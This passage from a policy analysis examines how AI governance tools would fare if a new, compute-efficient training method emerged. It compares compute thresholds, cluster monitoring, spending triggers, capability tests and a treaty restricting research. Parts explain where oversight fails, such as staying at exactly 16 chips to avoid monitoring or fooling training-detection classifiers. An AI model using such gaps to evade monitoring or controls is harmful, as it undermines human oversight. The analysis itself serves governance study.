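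The best-supported part of the argument is that a better method exists, since people learn to speak from far fewer words than an LLM needs, and a brain runs on about 20 watts. It is less clear that the method is simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If only 1% of that described how the brain learns, it would still be as long as a program of well over 100,000 lines. Byrnes would expect most of those details to be unnecessary, as feathers are for aircraft, but that is a judgement about a method nobody has seen.

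The most obvious reply to the compute premise is that new methods have usually needed scale before they worked. The transformer did, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could trace appeared only in larger models. The RoboJEPA results fit the same pattern for robots. LeCun's world models are also far less efficient than a brain. Dina reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from text. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 60 times as much video and still dropped the box in most of its attempts to grip it.

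That is good evidence about the methods we have, but Byrnes argues that it is little evidence about the brain-like systems he has in mind. In a later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he examined why language models have become more efficient, and he has since argued that the reasons have to do with their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives him some indirect support, since it treats the importance of scale in past improvements as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the amount of future progress.

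Byrnes's figure may well be too low. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match what a brain does. Over 20 years that comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, thirty times Byrnes's figure. Memory is another difficulty. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take about 3,000 of the largest gaming graphics cards, although a program might need far fewer connections.

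The exact figure for Byrnes's system matters very little for the thresholds. Training with 6 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $900,000, and that amount of compute is 6% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 0.6% of the threshold in the American laws.

Discovering the method would also take many experiments, which need compute, but this is not very reassuring. A thousand experiments at 2 × 10^22 FLOP each would cost $28 million in total, which AMI, Ineffable Intelligence or Flapping Airplanes could afford, and no single model would come near a compute threshold.

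AlphaZero provides some evidence on whether the method would look unimpressive until late. It went from random play to beating a leading chess program in about four hours of training, so a system that starts from nothing can improve extremely fast. But it used about 5,000 specialized chips, and it had the exact rules of chess, which let it simulate millions of games. A system learning to run a company or design a virus would have no such simulator. It would learn partly from the real world, which is slow and expensive. Zholus and colleagues mention the same problem for robots, whose data is scarce.

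The world-model results are mixed on whether progress is gradual or sudden. RoboJEPA improved smoothly enough for its team to forecast the improvement. The maze results in *H-JEPA* rose from 18% to 73% after a design change, and almost nobody outside the field noticed. A jump in a toy maze is very far from superintelligence, but Byrnes expects early progress to look roughly like this. Nobody could tell from such a result alone whether the next jump would matter.

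LeCun disagrees with Byrnes's whole account. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would not arrive in a single event, and that there was no single secret to discover. He expects systems to learn how the world works first, then to acquire memory and planning, with years of work on each. His view deserves weight because he knows these methods as well as anyone and his own approach has improved steadily so far, but he also has a company's interests to defend. And he is describing the path he expects to take, whereas Byrnes is worried about what any of thousands of researchers might stumble on.

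Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich, because people are usually looking for them. AI now has more people looking than almost any other field. An easy and far better method is therefore less likely to have gone unnoticed, but if one does exist, someone is more likely to find it.

There is no direct experimental evidence yet for or against the last premise, that superhuman ability would follow quickly. Byrnes can't think of anything that would slow progress down. His critics can suggest obstacles, such as the need for real-world experience or a long list of small engineering problems, but they can't show that a brain-like system would face them.

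### Would larger companies catch up?

Larger firms tend to copy methods that work. After OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, DeepSeek matched it within about four months. In world models, the large firms haven't had to wait for startups. Google has its Genie models, Meta built the largest joint-embedding predictor, and AMD bought World Labs. The RoboJEPA team has released its models and code, so others can build on them.

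Copying would help governance by soon putting a startup's method in use at companies that have safety frameworks, experienced testers and regular contact with regulators, but only if there were time. Four months would be soon enough for others to understand the method and build some defences if the dangerous period lasted two years, but a period of a few weeks would be over before they had finished. Copying would also multiply the number of groups with the method, and if training cost $28,000, most of them would not be large companies.

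### An AI system might find the method first

Byrnes doubts that a leading lab's AI will discover the new method before a startup does. He expects language models to remain useful research tools, like search engines, and not to become independent researchers. He adds that who makes the discovery matters little to him, because the danger comes afterward.

His doubts look weaker now than they did in 2025. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, as an example of how an important idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The example still supports the original point that hard ideas can stay hidden for a long time and then appear suddenly, but it also suggests that language models can help find them.

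A proof is easier to check than a learning method, which researchers have to train and test, perhaps at several scales. But AI systems are doing some of that work too. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a faster way to do one of the calculations in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%. This was a small refinement of an existing method, and finding a different method would be much harder. Reports of such successes also rarely mention how often the systems failed.

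Leading labs have an advantage in this search because they can use their strongest models before anyone else and have the chips to run many copies of them on the same problem. If one of these labs made the discovery, its safety framework would offer some protection, since several of the frameworks treat the automation of AI research as a danger in itself. California's and New York's laws would cover the large model that did the research, but the small model it produced could fall below their threshold.

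Startups can also rent the best public models. A lab with a promising idea but too few engineers could have an AI write its code and run its experiments. Better language models might therefore bring Byrnes's scenario closer, even if he is right that they will never be the dangerous systems themselves.

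## Which government tools would survive a change of method, and what could replace the rest?

Governments would keep most of their tools, apart from the safety tests, if the next powerful AI system were a world model or a simulator agent that took thousands of chips to train. If it were a model that anybody could train on a few dozen chips, governments would lose most of those tools. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, liability and industry-specific laws would survive either change, but they usually work only after something has gone wrong. Every proposed replacement has a gap or a serious drawback. Restricting research itself would reach furthest, but it would stop a lot of harmless work.

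### Why a new method would be hard to undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the power to restrain AI development, even if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at MIRI and starts from its plan for halting the development of superintelligence. Under that plan, governments would ban training above a compute threshold, keep large groups of chips in monitored data centers, and restrict research that could make the threshold useless.

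Barnett lists 15 ways this plan could fail and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five covers both new methods and reasoning models that gain ability from longer use. The other four are steady gains in efficiency, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can run without human help. The rating makes sense because a government can reverse a decision about inspections or chip sales, but it can't take away researchers' knowledge of how to train a model.

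The plan depends on advanced models needing large, monitored clusters to train and on models below the threshold staying harmless. A method that produced Case 2, the small language model that matches the world's best, would break both conditions. Barnett calls this possibility speculative and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Barnett advises acting early because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies. This is good advice for chip smuggling, which gets steadily harder to reverse. It helps less with a new method, since three of Barnett's five recommendations concern hardware: tracking existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing in few hands, and developing ways to monitor what chips are doing. The other two would still be useful: diplomacy, and closer tracking of AI capabilities through mandatory reports and whistleblower protection.

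Caputo (2025) raised a similar worry for a different reason in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. In early 2025, the leading companies seemed to be gaining less from larger pre-training runs. Caputo argued that scaling had helped regulators see advances coming and aim their rules at a few rich companies. If progress came from something other than scaling, more companies might catch up with the leaders, and their methods would be less predictable.

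The slowdown Caputo described didn't last, since OpenAI's pre-training improved unusually fast in 2026. But the argument doesn't depend on why the method changes, and it applies more strongly to a startup that never used large-scale pre-training.

### Tools that depend on chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that regulators like computing power because they can detect it, deny it to people and measure it. World models and simulator agents run on much the same chips as LLMs, so regulators could still do all three, even if the amount of computing power were a weaker indicator of danger. A very efficient model would use too few chips for regulators to detect them or deny access to them.

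Compute thresholds become less effective as methods improve, and a new method would also expose weaknesses in how compute is measured. Ansari points out that existing rules rely on the figures companies report, with no independent technical check. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask what would count as training compute if a model kept learning after its release. If regulators counted all the compute used to run it, many ordinary products would exceed the threshold, but counting only the original training would miss much of what made the system capable. This would be a practical question for Ineffable Intelligence, whose agents are supposed to learn mostly from experience.

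The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, on the assumption that nobody can build a leading model without them. Caputo notes that the controls would restrict the wrong input if algorithms or data became the main one. Chips might also become plentiful if the leading companies needed fewer of them. The controls have little effect on what AMI Labs or World Labs can build, since neither is in a country they target. They would matter more after a breakthrough, because they affect who can copy it. A Chinese company could easily copy Case 2, since DeepSeek used about 55 times as much compute to pre-train V3. Copying Case 3, the simulator agent, would take thousands of chips, so the controls could slow it down.

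Tracking large clusters relies on detection, which gets harder as the cluster shrinks. Suppose each lab wants to finish training in three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, on H100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

chips needed = training compute / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million)

| | Case 1: world model | Case 2: small language model | Case 3: simulator agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^25 |
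| H100 chips for a three-month run | about 310 | about 19 | about 6,400 |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $1.3 million | $83,000 | $28 million |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that intelligence agencies can probably find hidden data centers with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. By those estimates, a government might find the cluster behind Case 3, would need some luck with Case 1, and would almost certainly miss Case 2.

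When a startup rents its chips, the cloud provider already keeps billing records of how many it used and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable for monitoring now. Software can also recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. One set of classifiers was 95% accurate across ten model architectures, but it is unclear how well they would do against a customer trying to fool them. They might also struggle with an agent that alternates between acting in a simulator and learning from the results.

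President Biden's 2023 order did require reporting of computing clusters, but only those capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s at full rated speed, so none of the three cases would have come close to the threshold.

### Watching a few known companies

Caputo suspects that officials also rely on knowing who the leading AI companies are, though the laws don't mention this. Whenever OpenAI makes a new model, the European Commission can look at it. This would stop working if dozens of companies could reach the frontier, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, might not have enough staff. Caputo thinks China could cope better because it has kept a register of algorithms from many companies since 2021.

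Governments could track lines of research instead of companies, since there will probably be fewer promising methods than companies pursuing them. This is quite practical for today's alternative-paradigm labs. Only about a dozen are well known, they announce their funding, and some of their researchers publish. A single well-informed official could keep up with joint-embedding world models and notice a result like the jump in *H-JEPA*'s maze scores, though they might not know what it meant. The approach would fail against a lab that published nothing, and in the later part of Steven Byrnes's scenario, when tens of thousands of groups could train their own brain-like systems.

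### Tools that respond to harm

Incident reporting should survive any change of method, because a company can report that its system injured someone or broke into a network no matter how the system was built. But present laws tie reporting to tools that wouldn't survive. American states require reports only above their compute threshold, and the EU requires them only for models with systemic risk. Legislatures could remove these limits without burdening many startups, because a company with no serious incidents would have nothing to file. Reporting might still come too late, since the first incident could be a catastrophe.

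Whistleblowers can give an earlier warning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties the agency collects. The program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It would be harder to make this work at a startup. Anonymity offers little protection in a company with 15 researchers, and there is no penalty to share if the company has broken no law. The employee also has to recognize the danger, which is difficult if the system looks unimpressive until late in its development.

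Liability doesn't depend on a compute threshold either. American common law already requires people to take reasonable care, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, so a person injured by a startup's robot can sue whether or not the robot's model counts as frontier AI. But a startup worth $20 million could pay for only 2% of a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could work out what to charge for a kind of system nobody has used before.

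Sector law, the rules for particular industries and products, also survives because it concerns what a machine does. A surgical robot has to meet medical device rules whether it plans with Case 1 or with an LLM. But a model still in a research lab doesn't belong to an industry yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on how AI is used can apply very broadly. They argue that under a 2025 Texas bill, an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

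### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion in a year on research toward broadly capable AI. The definition includes models trained on "natural language or other modalities", so it covers models trained on video, and AMI's goal of building highly capable general models fits the rest of it. Ineffable Intelligence could again argue that it falls outside the definition because a simulator isn't a dataset.

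The spending test would still exclude nearly all the startups. Renting chips for the final training run costs $28 million in Case 3 and far less in the other two. If AMI has to make its $1.03 billion last the five years or so until it has something to sell, it can spend only about $200 million a year.

The rule works well for unusual research inside large companies. If Google built Case 2, the company would already have duties, even though the chips for the final run cost only $83,000. The rule also avoids a question that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about compute thresholds. Suppose a company's largest model discovers a new design, and the company uses that design to train a small model. Under a compute threshold, regulators would have to decide whether the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total, but a rule about the company covers both models. It also covers two models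 that are dangerous only in combination, provided that one company controls both.

A trigger of $100 million in spending a year would cover AMI, on the estimate above. It would cover Flapping Airplanes, which launched with $180 million, only in a year when it spent more than half of that. Some of the other companies covered would be making nothing more dangerous than video tools, but a company with that budget can afford to write a safety framework. Spending is also a much better measure than revenue for a lab with no product. The maker of Case 2 could still fall outside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the same problem with developers behind the frontier, writing that if dangerous capabilities spread that far, "we do not have any very good answer".

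*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would apply federal rules to developers that have both started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and government examiners would check that they did. The rules would include models that a company uses only internally.

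None of the three test cases meets the compute half of the trigger. The startup with the larger world model, described earlier, would meet both halves. Its training run would cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. For this company, ARI's plan would improve on the state laws, which don't require it to have a safety framework.

Because of the word "and", a lab that spent $1 billion on hundreds of medium-sized training runs would not be covered, since it would never meet the compute condition. With "or", ARI's rules would cover that lab and any other company that spent $100 million on training. Neither version would cover a lab that needed only a small budget to find the kind of method Byrnes describes.

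ARI knows that compute is an imperfect measure, so it wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Regular review is sensible, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that an expert panel with the power to change a threshold still has to work out which number to choose. No number would cover Case 2 without also covering many harmless models.

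Another part of the plan would work better if the method changed. Covered companies would report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and within four business days of any major change. ARI describes the kinds of research in broad terms so the reports would still make sense if the technology changed. Officials might learn within days if a leading company's AI found a much more efficient way to train models, but they would not learn of the same discovery at a startup below the trigger.

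### Registering chips and other inputs

Governments could require everyone with a sizable cluster to register it. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and would move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab, so the rule would burden many academics who don't work on frontier AI.

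It would catch Cases 1 and 3, but the maker of Case 2 could stay at exactly 16 chips. Training would then take about 109 days at the speed used in the table, or 44 days with the faster, lower-precision arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, though smaller clusters are harder to find.

A milder version would make cloud providers check who their customers are and count the chip-hours each one uses. A provider could alert officials when a customer approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. This would work well for Case 3 but less well for Case 2, which needs about 42,000 chip-hours, an amount that would hardly stand out from ordinary use at a large provider.

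Caputo also considers counting the compute used to run models after training. That would help with reasoning models, which use a lot of it. But Ansari warns in *Beyond Training* that the amount needed also falls as methods improve, and a model like the one in Case 2 could run on a phone, where no cloud provider would see it.

A government could also regulate data, either by requiring extra tests for any model trained on sensitive biological data or by letting only approved researchers use that data. Such a rule might work for DNA models, but it would do little about Case 1, which learns from video, or Case 3, which generates its own experience.

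### Defining danger by capability, and the burden on startups

The most direct answer to Case 2 is to regulate models by what they can do. Such a definition doesn't have to mention language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks a system can perform, and it includes models that predict the structure of many classes of molecule. A law with that definition could cover a world model useful for robots, cars and factories, or an agent with equally broad skills.

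A rule triggered by dangerous abilities requires someone to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule would discourage companies from looking for these abilities, since a company that never tested its model would never learn that it had new duties. They also note that such abilities tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

A better trigger would use results that companies want to publish anyway. Magic's policy uses a public programming benchmark as its trigger, and a startup has strong reason to show investors a high score. Some drafts of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered models that performed about as well as those above the compute threshold. Such a clause would have covered Case 2 as soon as its maker published the results. OpenAI's perplexity proposal has a similar aim, but it works only for models that predict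 text.

The main objection to requiring dangerous-capability tests on every new model is the cost to startups. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that such a requirement would put many of them out of business and entrench the largest companies. Nearly all the tests would find nothing. A compute threshold spares small companies the expense of testing.

This is a strong objection to running full tests on every model, but a much weaker one to a cheap check that decides which models need them. If there are N new models a year, the total cost of checking them in two stages is:

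cost = N × (c + q × T)

Here c is the price of the first check, q is the share of models it flags, and T is the price of a full evaluation. At illustrative prices of $2,000 for a first check and $500,000 for a full evaluation, fully evaluating 1,000 models would cost $500 million. The two-stage system would cost $27 million if the first check flagged 5% of them. The startups behind the 950 models that passed the first check would pay $2,000 per model, or nothing if the government covered it. The first check would miss some dangerous models, but a compute threshold would always miss Case 2.

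For Case 2, the first check could be an automated set of benchmark questions, which would flag the model within hours because almost no other model of that size could answer them. Case 1 can't answer questions, and retraining Case 3 to look for hidden skills would cost about $280,000 in chip rental even at 1% of its original compute. For those two, the cheap first check would have to be a form on which the company states which data or simulators it used, what equipment the system can control and how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. An official could then pick out an agent trained on simulated computer networks and ignore one that had only stacked boxes.

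A form depends on the company's honesty and its understanding of its own system. Penalties for false answers would help with honesty but not with understanding. Officials would also have to decide which startups must fill it in, and could reasonably do so with a fairly low spending threshold.

Caputo suggests that governments could subsidize or automate evaluations, and offer free ones that could earn a lab a safety accreditation. A startup could use the accreditation to attract customers or get cheaper insurance. That would appeal to Inception or Liquid AI, which sell models to businesses. A lab with no customers, such as AMI, would have less reason to volunteer.

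### Restricting the research itself

The measures above apply to systems that someone is training or has already built. MIRI's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, also covers the research that comes before training. The version by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

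Scher and colleagues concede that these limits would fail if researchers succeeded with something other than deep learning, the method based on many-layered neural networks that nearly all current AI uses. They expect such alternatives to need far less compute. Their draft therefore also restricts research into general training methods that would greatly increase capability or reduce the compute required.

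*Article VIII*, a companion draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the risks of superintelligence, explicitly restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". That phrase would not cover most of the labs discussed here, since world models, diffusion models and agents that learn by trial and error are all forms of machine learning. The article's restriction on better or more efficient ways to create frontier models would probably cover some of them. Flapping Airplanes, which exists to find a way of learning from much less data, might have to close or change its business.

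Under the main draft, Case 3 would be illegal because it uses 20 times the compute limit. Case 1 would be just below the limit and need approval, and inspectors would check that its maker used only approved methods. The draft makes exceptions for narrow uses, so a version for self-driving cars might pass. Case 2 would also need approval, and its new method would be evidence of illegal research.

| Proposal | Case 1: world model | Case 2: small language model | Case 3: simulator agent | Harmless work it would burden |
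|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company spends $1 billion a year on research | Only inside a large company | Only inside a large company | Only inside a large company | Little |
| ARI's 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Missed | Missed | Missed | Little |
| Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | Caught | Could avoid it | Caught | Universities and small companies |
| Definition by capability | Caught if general and someone can test it | Caught | Caught if general and someone can test it | All developers, unless the first check is cheap |
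| MIRI's treaty | Needs approval | Illegal if the method is new | Illegal | Most research on general AI methods |

The treaty is the only proposal here that might prevent anyone from discovering a dangerous method, but enforcing it would be very hard. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including interviews, search warrants, automated review of companies' code and sting operations. Many past innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. One of the three groups Scher worries about is rogue academics and others with few resources, who might get ahead through a new paradigm.

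Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter. Under Article IX of the companion draft, each country would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalized those who broke the rules. That might work for people who move between well-known labs, but it would work less well for Byrnes's unknown group with an idea from brain science, because the agency might not think to contact them.

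Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the pace of discovery fell in proportion, a discovery that would otherwise take five years would take 50 to 500. But a breakthrough may depend more on one person having the right idea than on how many people are looking, and the people who kept working in secret would be the least cautious.

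Caputo thinks that restricting ideas would probably not work for long and would do too much harm, except perhaps in some very narrow and dangerous areas. AI methods spread quickly even when companies try to keep them secret, and governments could easily abuse the power to restrict them. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They acknowledge that there isn't the political will for a treaty restricting research.

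Someone who shares their estimate of the danger could reasonably accept that downside. The case for the treaty is much weaker for someone who thinks the danger is small or distant. Its broad ban could also stop research into safer kinds of AI, unless the treaty's officials were good at telling that research apart from dangerous research. LeCun may be wrong that his design would be controllable, but if a safer kind of AI exists, researchers will have to experiment with new methods to find it.

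AI systems that do research would make enforcement even harder. Interviews with staff reveal less when software generates most of the ideas, and a small model can run on hardware that inspectors don't know about. One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Such monitoring would help mainly with systems that companies run in large data centers, where inspectors would already be looking.
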